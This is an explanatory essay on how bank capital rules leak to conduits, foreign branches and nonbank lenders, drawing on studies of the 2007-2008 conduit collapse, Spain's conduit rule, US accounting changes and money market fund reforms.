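A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Its depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank may have lent it to a homebuyer for 25 years. If too many withdraw at once, the bank has to sell loans quickly for less than they are worth, and such a run can ruin even a sound bank. The bank also loses money when borrowers don't repay.

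Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, and most of it comes from shareholders. Suppose a bank lends $100, using $92 of borrowed money and $8 of capital. It can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. A capital requirement sets a minimum for capital. Basel I, the international standard of 1988, set the minimum at 8% of the bank's assets, with safer assets counting for less.

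Banks usually prefer to hold less capital. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, give two main reasons why equity, the money that shareholders put in, costs a bank more than debt. Tax systems favour debt, and investors who can't judge a bank's condition will pay less for its new shares. Some economists doubt that the difference is large. Even if it is small, a bank's owners don't bear the full cost of its failure, which can hurt other banks and cut off credit to businesses, so they tend to choose less capital than would be best for the economy.

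### The boundary problem

Suppose a bank and a finance company offer the same loan of 100, and only the bank has to hold 8 of capital against it. If equity costs 5 percentage points a year more than debt, the requirement adds 0.40 a year to the bank's costs. The finance company can charge slightly less than the bank and win the customer.

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, argues that effective regulation puts firms inside the perimeter at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves outwards. A rule that cost firms nothing would not drive business out, but it would probably not change their behaviour either. Goodhart accepts that complaints about unfair competition, inefficiency and higher borrowing rates will be partly right wherever the boundary is drawn.

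Arseneau, Brang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* that investors who funded unregulated lenders for a better return may rush back to the protected banks in a panic. The unregulated lenders then lose their funding just when they most need it.

By late 2007, American firms that did the work of banks without bank-style regulation held roughly $10 trillion, about as much as the banks themselves, according to *The Perimeter of Financial Regulation* (Carvajal, Dodd and colleagues, 2009), a paper by International Monetary Fund staff. The estimate includes investment banks, which faced some other regulation.

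The regulated share of finance can grow despite leakage. Arseneau and colleagues measured the share of American financial assets held by institutions under some form of prudential regulation, which is intended to keep firms from failing. That share rose from about 65% in the early 1980s to about 75% in 2020, although the part overseen by bank regulators became relatively smaller. In the years before the 2008 crisis, however, institutions outside prudential regulation played a larger role in the growth of credit. The figures also exclude hedge funds and private equity firms, where some lending could have moved.

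### How a conduit worked

Banks could set up their own outside entities rather than lose business to outsiders. These entities, called conduits, were legally separate from the bank and held assets for which it would otherwise have needed capital. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) covers almost every conduit that operated between 2001 and 2009.

The conduit bought loans and securities that typically had high credit ratings and three to five years left to maturity. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt usually due within 30 days. The main buyers were money market funds, which invest in safe, short-term debt. Each time some paper came due, the conduit sold new paper to pay it off. Like a bank, it borrowed short-term and lent long-term, but it had no insured deposits.

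Buyers of the conduit's paper wanted protection in case it could not sell new paper. The sponsor, the bank that had set up the conduit, promised to pay them if that happened. The wording of that promise determined how much capital the sponsor had to hold.

A credit guarantee required the bank to pay even if the assets defaulted, and regulators treated it like a loan on the bank's own balance sheet. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators assumed this kind of guarantee covered a temporary shortage of buyers rather than bad loans, so they required banks to hold little or no capital against it.

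In practice, a liquidity guarantee covered bad loans too, because banks defined default so narrowly that the exception for defaulted assets rarely mattered. Assets typically counted as in default only once a rating agency downgraded them below investment grade or late payments passed a set level. Both usually happened slowly, while half of the outstanding paper came due within 28 days. Investors who heard bad news could refuse to buy new paper and collect their money from the bank before anyone declared a default.

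The table shows the capital a bank needed for every 100 of ordinary loans, and what that capital cost per year if equity cost 5 percentage points more than debt.

| Where the loans were | Capital needed | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | 8 | 0.40 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 8 | 0.40 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US before 2004 and most of Europe | 0 | 0 |
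| The same, US after a July 2004 rule | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| The same, under the standard version of Basel II, which some European banks had adopted by 2007 | 1.6 | 0.08 |

A bank using the 2004 American rule therefore saved:

(8 − 0.8) × 5% = 0.36 per 100 of loans each year

On a conduit of $10 billion, the lower capital requirement saved a bank $36 million a year. From the accounts of two banks, Acharya and colleagues estimate that conduits earned their sponsors only about $0.10 a year per $100 of assets. A bank would have kept $0.06 of that after paying for $0.80 of capital, but would have lost $0.30 if it had to hold the full $8, so by this estimate conduits made money only because of the lower requirement.

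### Evidence that capital rules were the motive

American accounting rule-makers tried to close this gap after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used similar vehicles to hide its debts. In 2003 they told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets. A bank could avoid this by selling notes that absorbed a conduit's expected loss. Such assets had rarely defaulted, so the expected loss was tiny, and notes worth about 0.1% of the assets were enough to cover it. The bank kept the risk of any larger loss. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

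In July 2004, bank regulators confirmed that conduit assets would not count towards risk-weighted capital requirements, and set a low capital charge on liquidity guarantees instead. Conduits had stopped growing while the rules were in doubt. Between September 2004 and July 2007, commercial paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks rose from $500 billion to $900 billion.

The timing alone is weak evidence, since many kinds of lending grew quickly in those years. Two comparisons by Acharya and colleagues are more convincing. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees. This pattern did not appear for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved the bank no capital. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required full capital for conduits, banks did not sponsor any.

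### Who bore the losses in 2007 and 2008

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points. Investors stopped buying the conduits' new commercial paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

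Sponsors had to make up the difference. No investor with a credit or liquidity guarantee had suffered a default by the end of 2008. Guarantees were weaker at conduits that could delay repayment, where 7.4% of the paper defaulted, and at those that had also issued longer-term debt without protection, where 16.6% did. Overall, conduits and their sponsors repaid 97.5% of the paper in full.

Nobody published the total losses on conduit assets. Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, which would mean losses of $68 billion to $204 billion for sponsors and only $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion for outside investors. The totals are rough, but the split between sponsors and investors is more reliable because it depends mainly on who had a guarantee.

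Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank, had sponsored $12.5 billion of commercial paper with $1.3 billion of capital. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a bailout eight days after the run began. Capital equal to 8% of the conduit's assets would not have covered a 15% loss. Acharya and colleagues argue that a full capital charge would have helped mainly by discouraging banks from setting up conduits.

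Carvajal and colleagues similarly concluded that, in the wider financial system, moving risk to unregulated entities had allowed banks to take on more risk per unit of capital but had not protected them from the losses.

### Foreign branches in the UK

A conduit shows how leakage can happen. Aiyar and colleagues measured how much of a rule's effect leakage undid in the UK, where the regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate capital requirement for each bank. The requirements ranged from 8% to 23% of risk-weighted assets, and the FSA changed them from time to time.

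The FSA set capital requirements for British banks and for foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate companies. A foreign bank's branches are legally part of the parent, so the parent's home regulator set their requirement, usually at 8%. A foreign bank's London branch could therefore lend to the same customers as a British bank under a different capital requirement.

The study covered 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches between 1998 and 2007. When the FSA raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, growth in its lending to non-financial businesses fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. The researchers matched each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When higher requirements cut the regulated banks' lending by 1%, the branches' lending rose by about 3%.

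The average branch lent only £630 million, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more branches. The share of the lost lending that they replaced was therefore about:

3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) = 0.33

The researchers found little sign that the FSA had raised requirements because banks were already making bad loans and about to cut back, which would have made this result misleading. The FSA's reviews focused on banks' organisation and systems, and changes in loan losses did not predict changes in the requirements.

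The true leakage was probably higher than a third, because the study did not count loans made from other countries or bonds that companies sold instead of borrowing from banks. Still, about two-thirds of the rule's effect remained after accounting for the foreign branches. London also has unusually many foreign branches, so the figure may not apply to other countries.

### Mortgage lenders in the United States

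After the financial crisis, American banks lost much of the mortgage market to "shadow banks", here meaning lenders that do not take deposits. These lenders' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018).

The researchers looked at four new burdens on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. These affected banks more in some places than others, so the researchers could compare local markets. Banks retreated further where the burdens were heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

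Shadow banks also had better technology. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than their rivals and still grew, apparently because borrowers found their service better. Using a model of the mortgage market, Buchak and colleagues estimated that regulation accounted for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%.

The American 60% can't be compared with the UK's one-third, because it is the share of competitors' growth that regulation caused, while the UK figure is the share of lost lending that competitors replaced. The American estimate also depends more on a model's assumptions. But it shows why a regulator should not treat every move across a perimeter as an attempt to avoid the rules, since a better product would have drawn some of these customers away from banks anyway.

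### Leveraged loans and the banks behind the new lenders

In March 2013, American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending, which is lending to companies that already have a lot of debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors clarified what they wanted. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds and finance companies.

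Kim and colleagues did not find that the nonbanks had laxer lending policies than the banks, but they found that the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for their additional leveraged loans. If so, banks had stopped making some risky loans directly and begun to fund the firms that made them.

A bank that lends to a nonbank lender is safer than if it had made the nonbank's loans itself, because the nonbank's owners take the first losses. But the bank still loses money if the nonbank fails. The evidence that bank money funds particular loans is indirect, because when a nonbank borrows more, it may be impossible to tell which of its loans the money paid for.

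In a May 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman said that banks' lending to nonbanks had grown faster than every other category of bank lending over the past decade. She put American private credit (loans to companies by investment funds and similar lenders) at about $1.4 trillion, or roughly 10% of corporate borrowing.

### Three forms of leakage

In these cases, activity crossed the perimeter in three different ways, which matters for anyone trying to bring it back.

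| Form | Example | How losses can return to banks | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle still tied to a bank | Conduits | Through the sponsor's guarantee | The bank's own regulator |
| An independent rival | US mortgage and leveraged lenders | Through bank loans to the rival | The bank regulator only indirectly, unless legislators widen the perimeter |
| A move to another country's rules | Foreign branches in the UK | Through the foreign parent or its dealings with local banks | The home regulator, by agreement |

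A regulator can deal with a tied vehicle by making its sponsor hold capital against it, as Spain and Portugal did before the crisis and other countries did in various ways afterwards. An independent lender has no sponsor, so legislators have to regulate either the activity or the firm itself.

*Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) distinguishes the boundary between countries from the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms. The foreign branches in London were regulated banks, but regulators outside the UK set their capital rules. Basel III, the standard that followed the crisis, addresses this for one kind of capital requirement through reciprocity. When a country sets a higher requirement, foreign regulators apply it to their own banks' lending in that country.

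The forms can also overlap. Some foreign banks had both a subsidiary and a branch in the UK and could move loans between them. In *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) found leakage both through these transfers and through competition between unrelated banks. They concluded that making each foreign bank choose between a branch and a subsidiary would not solve the problem. The leveraged lenders were a different kind of overlap, because they were independent firms that relied partly on bank money.

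### Four tests of a perimeter

A fall in risky lending by banks isn't enough to show that a rule has worked. Its success also depends on whether the activity stayed inside the regulatory perimeter or returned to it, whether total risk fell, whether the result lasted, and what drawbacks the rule had.

A regulator has to measure both the activity its rules cover and the activity they don't to judge where the activity went. In the UK, about a third of the lost lending reappeared at foreign branches. Some activity may also stop altogether, which can be a success if it existed only to avoid the rules. The Spanish and Portuguese banks that never sponsored conduits are an example.

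Total risk is harder to measure. Seru (2019), who worked on the mortgage study, argues that any analysis of a rule must consider its effects on banks and shadow banks together. Suppose a rule cuts bank lending by 100, and outside lenders replace 33 of it. Expected losses across the two groups will fall unless the outside loans lose, on average, more than three times as much as the bank loans they replaced. Even then, the risk of a run could increase if the outside lenders depend on funding that investors can withdraw overnight.

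The evidence on leveraged loans is mixed. Biswas, Ozkan and Yin found that companies that borrowed from nonbanks became less profitable afterwards than similar companies that borrowed from banks. They suggest that nonbanks monitor borrowers less closely, so the borrowers take more risks. Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks' lending policies were no laxer. Both findings could be true, because a nonbank could be as careful as a bank when it makes a loan but monitor the borrower less closely afterwards. Neither result shows whether the guidance raised or lowered risk across the financial system.

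A rule may work at first and then fail because firms adapt or regulators change their minds. Both happened to the 2003 accounting rule on conduits within about a year. The leveraged lending guidance lasted longer, but two of the agencies behind it, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew it in December 2025. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Rule Shift Raises Leveraged Lending Risk for Banks and Nonbanks*, they called it too broad and acknowledged that it had pushed a significant amount of lending outside the banking system. The Structured Finance Association's *FSOC Report Shows Massive Growth in Global Nonbank Sector in 2024* (2025) notes that they now expect banks to follow general principles of safe lending instead.

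Leakage can thus become an argument for repealing the rule that caused it. Bowman makes a broader version of this argument in *When regulation reshapes markets*. She accepts that banks needed more capital after 2008, but thinks some requirements became excessive for the risks involved and forced banks to give up corporate lending. *Evolution of Debt Financing toward Less Regulated Financial Intermediaries* also attributes the shift mainly to tighter bank regulation and efforts to avoid it. That explains why the lending moved, but doesn't show that the rules were too strict. Regulators could also respond by extending similar rules to the new lenders.

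A regulatory perimeter prevents some loans from being made, and complying with it costs money. For conduits, Acharya and colleagues calculate that the 30 largest bank sponsors would have needed about $69 billion more capital to treat conduit assets like their own loans. At 5 percentage points a year, this would have cost them about $3.4 billion annually, against estimated losses to all sponsors of at least $68 billion. This rough comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a stricter rule, because other investors would probably have bought some of the same assets and lost money on them.

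Carvajal and colleagues warn that widening the perimeter can create new ways to avoid the rules, and can encourage risk-taking if investors assume that the government will rescue every firm it regulates. They therefore recommend stating clearly which firms would qualify for public support.

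## Rules that made banks answer for their separate vehicles

By requiring banks to hold capital for their conduits, regulators can cover these vehicles whatever their legal form, without changing which institutions they regulate. Before 2007, Spain and Portugal were almost the only countries with such a rule, so comparing them with other countries gives a rough test of how well it works.

### Spain, Portugal and the countries without the rule

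In the early 2000s, the Bank of Spain, which supervises Spanish banks, began to require 8% capital against assets in conduits, the same as for ordinary loans on a bank's balance sheet. It reportedly worried that banks would use conduits to take more risk during a housing boom (Acharya and Schnabl, 2010, *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?*). Portugal had a similar rule. Among conduits rated by Moody's, Acharya and Schnabl found no Spanish or Portuguese sponsor except Abbey National, the British subsidiary of Spain's Santander. They could not establish whether the Spanish rule applied to it.

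The table gives their figures for January 2007.

| Sponsor's home country | Capital for a liquidity guarantee, compared with a loan | Commercial paper from banks' conduits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One-tenth | $305 billion |
| Germany | None, or one-fifth under Basel II | $205 billion |
| United Kingdom | None, or one-fifth under Basel II | $158 billion |
| Netherlands | None, or one-fifth under Basel II | $126 billion |
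| France | None, or one-fifth under Basel II | $76 billion |
| Denmark, Sweden, Italy | None, or one-fifth under Basel II | Under $2 billion each |
| Spain, Portugal | The same | None, apart from Abbey National's |

The last two rows show why the comparison is weaker than it first appears. Of the 18 countries that Acharya and Schnabl compared, only eight had more than $10 billion of this paper. If the capital rule made no difference, two countries picked at random would both fall among the other ten fairly often:

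(10 ÷ 18) × (9 ÷ 17) = 0.29

Spain is better evidence than Portugal because it had two large international banks, and large banks were more likely to sponsor conduits. But Italy also had large banks, and they sponsored almost no conduits even though Italy had no such rule.

### Other reasons Spanish banks stayed out

In the 2009 interview *Spanish rules cushioned banks from the crisis, says top regulator*, José María Roldán, then head of regulation at the Bank of Spain, mainly credited the banks' simple business of taking deposits and making loans, and put his own institution's rules second. A regulator has little reason to play down his own rules, so his answer deserves some weight. The housing boom also gave Spanish banks plenty of lending at home, so they may have had less interest in buying American mortgage securities.

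Germany's figure is high partly because its regional banks were due to lose their state guarantees in 2005. Many borrowed cheaply while they still had the guarantees and put the money into conduits.

Differences within Europe offer somewhat better evidence that rules mattered. *Regulating the off-balance sheet exposure of banks* (Thiemann, 2011) compares how four countries decided whether a conduit belonged on its sponsor's balance sheet. A German bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet simply by not owning a stake in it. A French bank had to show that other parties bore most of the risk and received most of the reward. Spain's banking regulator wrote the accounting rules itself, and in a 2004 circular it told banks to include a vehicle on their balance sheets whenever it was unclear who controlled it.

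French banks still sponsored many conduits, but few of them bought securities just to earn slightly more than their borrowing costs. German, Dutch and British banks did a lot of that business. Thiemann points out that its margins were so thin that a modest capital charge could make it unprofitable.

How large the Spanish charge was is in dispute. Thiemann puts it at 1.6% of the guarantee rather than 8%. The difference matters if, as Acharya and colleagues estimated, a conduit earned its sponsor about $0.10 a year per $100 of assets. With equity costing 5 percentage points more than debt, the sponsor would break even at a capital charge of:

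0.10 ÷ 0.05 = $2 per $100 of assets

A charge of $1.60 would have left conduits a small profit, but a charge of $8 would have made them unviable. If Thiemann's figure is right, the strict accounting rule probably did more to discourage conduits than the charge on guarantees, because it brought the assets themselves onto the bank's books.

Accounting rules had little effect where regulators ignored them when setting capital requirements. Several large British and German banks adopted international accounting standards in the early 2000s and had to show their conduits on their published balance sheets. Their regulators still left the conduits out of the capital calculation, and the conduits kept growing.

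### What the Spanish rule did not prevent

Spanish banks avoided the losses on conduits but later suffered a severe crisis of their own. The Bank of Spain made banks hold capital against securitised loans (loans packaged and sold as securities) whenever they kept some of the risk. *Antes del diluvio* (Santos, 2014) recounts that Spain nevertheless became the largest securitisation market in the euro area. House prices tripled between early 1997 and early 2008, and lenders put a growing share of their money into mortgages, construction and property development.

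The cajas, savings banks that made about half of Spain's loans, had the worst losses. Local politicians controlled many of them and used them to finance favoured projects, including an amusement park in Valencia. Cajas had no ordinary shares, so nobody could take over a badly run one, and they could not easily raise capital after a loss. Spain had to ask for international financial assistance in June 2012 (Santos, *El Diluvio*).

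The Bank for International Settlements notes that Spanish banks came under considerable stress even though they had no direct exposure to risky American mortgages. In *Evolución del sistema bancario español en los últimos veinte años*, the Bank of Spain's current governor, Escrivá (2026), blames this stress on structural failings that had built up over years, combined with an exceptionally severe downturn.

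The rule on conduits determined how much capital a bank held for assets in a separate vehicle. It did not affect the quality of the loans that a caja made directly. The rule worked well at keeping activity inside the perimeter but did much less to limit total risk, although Thiemann thinks losses on conduits would have been a further shock to Spain's banks. Santos also sees harm in misplaced confidence, since officials knew about the property bubble but trusted their safeguards to keep the banks solvent.

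### The American rules from 2001 to 2007

After Enron's collapse, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, tried to put conduits on banks' balance sheets. Its January 2003 rule, FIN 46, required banks to consolidate conduits (include them in their own accounts), and trade publications expected full capital charges to follow.

In October 2003, four federal regulators temporarily let banks exclude the assets of consolidated conduits when calculating risk-weighted capital, and in July 2004 they made the exemption permanent. Banks also had to meet a leverage test, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. The conduits' assets still counted in that test, so banks sold small loss-absorbing notes that let them avoid consolidation.

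| Period | Rules in force | Asset-backed commercial paper in the US market |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2001 to late 2004 | Under review | Roughly flat; $650 billion in January 2004 |
| Late 2004 to July 2007 | Permanent capital exemption | Doubled to $1.3 trillion |
| August to December 2007 | Exemption still in force, but investors were fleeing | Fell to $833 billion |

Paper with liquidity guarantees grew strongly only at conduits that commercial banks sponsored. Acharya and colleagues found no such rise at conduits sponsored by mortgage lenders and structured finance companies, which faced looser capital rules and had less to gain from the exemption. The comparison is imperfect because these firms rarely used liquidity guarantees. Still, while a boom in mortgage lending could explain some of the growth, a boom alone should have helped these firms too.

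### The 2009 accounting changes and the crash

In June 2009, FASB issued two standards, FAS 166 and FAS 167, which took effect in January 2010. FAS 166 abolished a category of securitisation vehicle that had been exempt from consolidation. FAS 167 replaced numerical thresholds with a judgement about who has the power to direct the vehicle and who is exposed to its changing profits and losses. A bank with both the power and the exposure must consolidate the whole vehicle. Banks could no longer avoid consolidation by selling notes worth 0.1% of the assets. Bank regulators ended the 2004 capital exemption at about the same time, so banks had to hold capital against the assets they consolidated.

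The crash had already caused much of the decline before the new standards applied. The market shrank by 36% in the last five months of 2007, two years earlier. European conduits suggest how far the market would have shrunk without the new standards, because European banks mostly reported under international standards, whose new consolidation rule was not due until 2013. Thiemann cites a 2010 report by the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which found that paper from fully supported European conduits that invested in securities had fallen by 75%. Conduits that financed debts owed to companies by their customers, and similar loans, shrank by only 38%.

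The American standards had some effect of their own. In a sample of financial companies, the accounting firm Deloitte found that newly consolidated vehicles added assets equal to about 12% of the companies' balance sheets. If the sample was typical, companies brought back more than $1 trillion in assets, about half of what observers had expected. An official at the Banque de France told Thiemann that many banks had closed their conduits rather than consolidate them.

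One interview is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible, since a conduit that mainly saved capital had little purpose once the saving was gone. The market's collapse therefore cannot be attributed to the new standards. They more likely discouraged banks from rebuilding the market on the old terms.

### Support without a legal duty

A rule based on contracts misses banks that rescue their vehicles voluntarily. Step-in risk is the risk that a bank will support a troubled entity when it has no legal duty to, or will give more support than its contract requires.

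Citibank took on assets from its structured investment vehicles even though nothing obliged it to. The vehicles had issued long-term debt without full guarantees. Thiemann explains that Citibank depended on money market funds for much of its own borrowing, and those funds had bought the vehicles' debt. If Citibank had let the funds lose money, its own borrowing could have become more expensive or been cut off. The investment bank Bear Stearns had similarly lent $3.2 billion to one of its hedge funds in June 2007. Investors could not count on such rescues, since some structured investment vehicles defaulted.

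Canada's experience shows how hard it is to predict who will pay. In 2004, its regulator introduced a capital charge on ordinary liquidity guarantees but not on those that paid out only in a general market disruption. Most Canadian conduits switched to the exempt kind. Moody's and Standard & Poor's considered these guarantees too weak and stopped rating Canadian paper, but a local agency kept rating it.

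When investors withdrew in 2007, some Canadian banks paid, either because they thought they had to or because they wanted to protect their conduits' reputation. Others argued that the disruption was not general enough to require payment, and investors in their conduits took heavy losses. The exemption had moved some risk away from banks, but nobody could tell beforehand from its wording how much.

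The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published guidelines on step-in risk in October 2017. Under the guidelines, each bank should identify entities it might support, using signs such as sponsorship, shared branding and past rescues, and report its assessment to its supervisor. The Committee had considered capital charges in a 2015 draft, but the final guidelines contain no automatic charge. A supervisor who finds the assessment unconvincing can require more capital or liquidity, or treat the entity as part of the bank.

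The guidelines are not binding, and the Committee left it to countries to apply them by 2020. The European Union has written part of the idea into law. Since 2019, its supervisors have been able to require a bank to consolidate certain companies in which it has a stake, if there is a substantial risk that it would rescue them even though it has no duty to. Banks send their assessments to supervisors rather than publishing them, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the guidelines have led banks to hold more capital.

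### How long the rules lasted and what they cost

Rules of this kind have lasted longest when they left banks few exceptions to exploit. The Spanish rule kept working through the boom, but American banks found ways around FIN 46 in about a year. Before Basel II, many countries required banks to hold capital only against guarantees of a year or more, so banks wrote 364-day guarantees and renewed them when they expired.

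European legislators removed that incentive in 2010 by setting a single charge of about $4 of capital per $100 for guarantees of any length. By the earlier estimate, this would cost a sponsor $0.20 a year against earnings of $0.10. A charge well below the full $8 could therefore deter conduits that exist only to save capital, though the break-even charge would double if equity cost only 2.5 points more than debt.

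Newer rules can still leave gaps. The 2010 version of Basel III counted most guarantees in full towards a bank's leverage limit, but only 10% of any commitment that the bank could cancel without notice. Thiemann warns that a bank might offer cancellable support and then feel unable to cancel it in a crisis. FAS 167 takes account of changing profits and losses, so a bank might get around it by taking its income as fixed fees.

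The main drawback of these rules is that they also burden useful conduits. In early 2007, about $214 billion of commercial paper came from conduits that bought securities to profit from the difference in interest rates. Another $548 billion came from conduits that bought assets from several sellers, often the sponsor's clients, and held customers' unpaid bills, car loans and credit card debt. A uniform charge makes both kinds of conduit more expensive, so companies may pay more to borrow.

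Pacces and Nabilou (2017), in *The Law and Economics of Shadow Banking*, find a similar trade-off in limits on banks' total leverage. These limits make it more expensive for a bank to back outside vehicles, even if regulators can't measure the risk in each one, but they also penalise safe lending because they ignore risk. Spain accepted that drawback for conduits, and its credit boom suggests that the rule did not leave borrowers short of money.

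### A continuing link that a supervisor can see

Disregarding a vehicle's legal form works only if a bank is still connected to it. Conduits had to stay connected because they held almost no equity and investors wanted a bank's backing. Sponsors therefore had to convince accountants that a conduit was independent, while convincing rating agencies that it still depended on its sponsor. This dependence was public. When Standard & Poor's downgraded the conduit Romulus in April 2010, it cited the downgrade of the sponsor, Intesa Sanpaolo, as the reason.

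The bank bearing a conduit's risk may not be its sponsor. In January 2007, the Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored conduits with $68.6 billion of commercial paper, but it guaranteed $107.5 billion in all. The other $38.9 billion, more than a third of its exposure, was in conduits that other firms had set up. A rule based only on who set up a conduit would not have counted that $38.9 billion as ABN Amro's risk.

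Thiemann and Tröger (2020), in *The Case for a Normatively Charged Approach to Regulating Shadow Banking*, propose that supervisors start by asking who would bear the loss in a rare but severe crisis. If a bank would, it should face the same requirements as if it had taken the risk directly. Supervisors have to understand the new arrangement, but they don't have to decide whether it is good for society. Thiemann and Tröger therefore want them to talk regularly with the lawyers, auditors and consultants who design and check these arrangements, because these advisers learn about a hidden link long before it appears in a bank's accounts.

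That approach still depends on finding a link to the bank, and there is none if a bank sells a business outright or if an independent firm raises its own money and takes its own losses.

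## Rules that followed the activity, the firm or the whole market

When no bank backs a lender, regulators need another way to regulate it. They can write rules for an activity that apply to everyone who carries it out, or they can bring a particular firm under supervision. China wrote one set of rules for investment products and traced each product's money to its final use. Several authorities also monitor the whole financial system, including parts they have no power to regulate.

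### Activities and combinations of activities

An entity-based rule applies to a type of firm, such as a bank. An activity-based rule applies to an activity, such as mortgage lending, whoever carries it out. Activity-based rules seem like the natural way to prevent leakage, because a lender can't avoid them by moving its business to a different kind of firm. Supporters often summarize this approach as "same activity, same risk, same regulation".

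Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, argue that this slogan hides a problem. They classify rules by what they limit. An activity-based rule limits one activity by itself, such as by capping a mortgage relative to the value of the house. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities inside one firm. A bank's capital requirement is entity-based because it compares the loans the bank makes with how it funds them.

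Suppose two companies each hold 100 of five-year mortgages, all within the cap. The first funds them with 40 of shareholders' money and 60 of five-year bonds. The second uses 3 of shareholders' money and 97 of debt that falls due within 30 days. A loss of 5 leaves the first company with 35 of capital and makes the second insolvent. Even without losses, the second could fail if investors stopped renewing its debt. To treat the two companies differently, a rule has to compare their loans with their funding. A rule on mortgages treats them alike, and so does a rule that requires honest disclosure when a company sells short-term debt.

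High leverage and short-term funding cause most financial crises, and both arise from combining activities. Borio and colleagues therefore put entity-based rules at the core of financial regulation. Some proposals for AI would similarly regulate developers as firms. Borio and colleagues prefer activity-based rules where an activity can break down even if the firms survive, and where regulators can make it safer without looking at the rest of each firm's business. Operational standards for payment systems are an example. Regulators can also use both types, as when they cap mortgages and require banks to hold capital.

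Activity-based rules do not always create fair competition either. If one technology company handled most of a country's payments, its breakdown would do far more damage than a small rival's, so regulators would have good reason to hold it to a stricter standard.

### The 2008 run on money market funds

Money market funds, the main buyers of the conduits' commercial paper, take cash from households and companies. American "prime" funds invest it in the short-term debt of banks and companies, while government funds hold mainly government debt and loans secured by it. Until 2016, nearly all these funds kept their share price at $1 by rounding it to the nearest cent, so investors treated them much like bank accounts, although the money was uninsured.

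Rounding share prices to the nearest cent rewarded investors who left early. In a fund with 1,000 shares and $996 in assets, each share is worth $0.996, which rounds to $1. If holders of 500 shares withdraw at $1 each, the fund has $496 left for the other 500 shares, or $0.992 each. That rounds to $0.99, and the remaining investors bear the whole loss.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1% of the fund's assets, and the fund cut its share price to $0.97 the next day. Investors withdrew about $300 billion from prime funds within a week. The run eased only after the US Treasury guaranteed the funds and the Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy the funds' assets.

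The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators set up after the crisis, agreed that the funds were still dangerous. Arseneau and colleagues point out that the council could identify the risk and help design reforms, but only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could put them into effect.

### The 2014 reform and the move to government funds

The SEC adopted its main reform in July 2014 and gave the funds until October 2016 to comply. Prime funds for institutions, such as companies and pension funds, had to let their share price move with the value of their assets. The board of any prime fund could now also charge departing investors up to 2%, or block withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the assets the fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of its total. Government funds were exempt.

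Before the deadline, about $1 trillion moved from prime funds to government funds, partly because managers converted whole funds from one type to the other. The money left the funds the new rule targeted, but it went into safer funds that the SEC also supervised.

Banks and companies that had borrowed from prime funds had to find other lenders. The rate at which banks reported they could borrow dollars for three months rose by about a quarter of a percentage point between June and October 2016. Some of the money reached banks through the Federal Home Loan Banks, lenders that Congress created to support housing. Government funds bought more debt from these lenders, which lent more to large commercial banks.

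### Why investors ran again in March 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic hit markets, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds between 11 and 24 March 2020. That was a larger share than comparable funds lost in the 2008 run. The Federal Reserve again had to lend banks money to buy the funds' assets.

The floating price had removed the reward from rounding, but investors still had reason to leave before a fund ran short of cash. The 30% threshold gave them another. If a fund could turn 33% of its assets into cash within a week, and investors withdrew 5% of its assets, the share would fall to:

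(33 − 5) ÷ (100 − 5) = 29.5%

The board could then charge a fee or block withdrawals, so each investor wanted to be among the first 5% to leave. No fund did either in March 2020, but the SEC later concluded that the possibility had encouraged investors to withdraw.

According to Borio and colleagues, a liquidity requirement for each fund pushes managers to protect their own cash in a crisis, so they sell assets or stop lending just when everybody else does. Officials often call such rules activity-based, but under the stricter classification they are entity-based because they depend on each fund's balance sheet. A limit on withdrawals that depended on conditions across the market would be activity-based.

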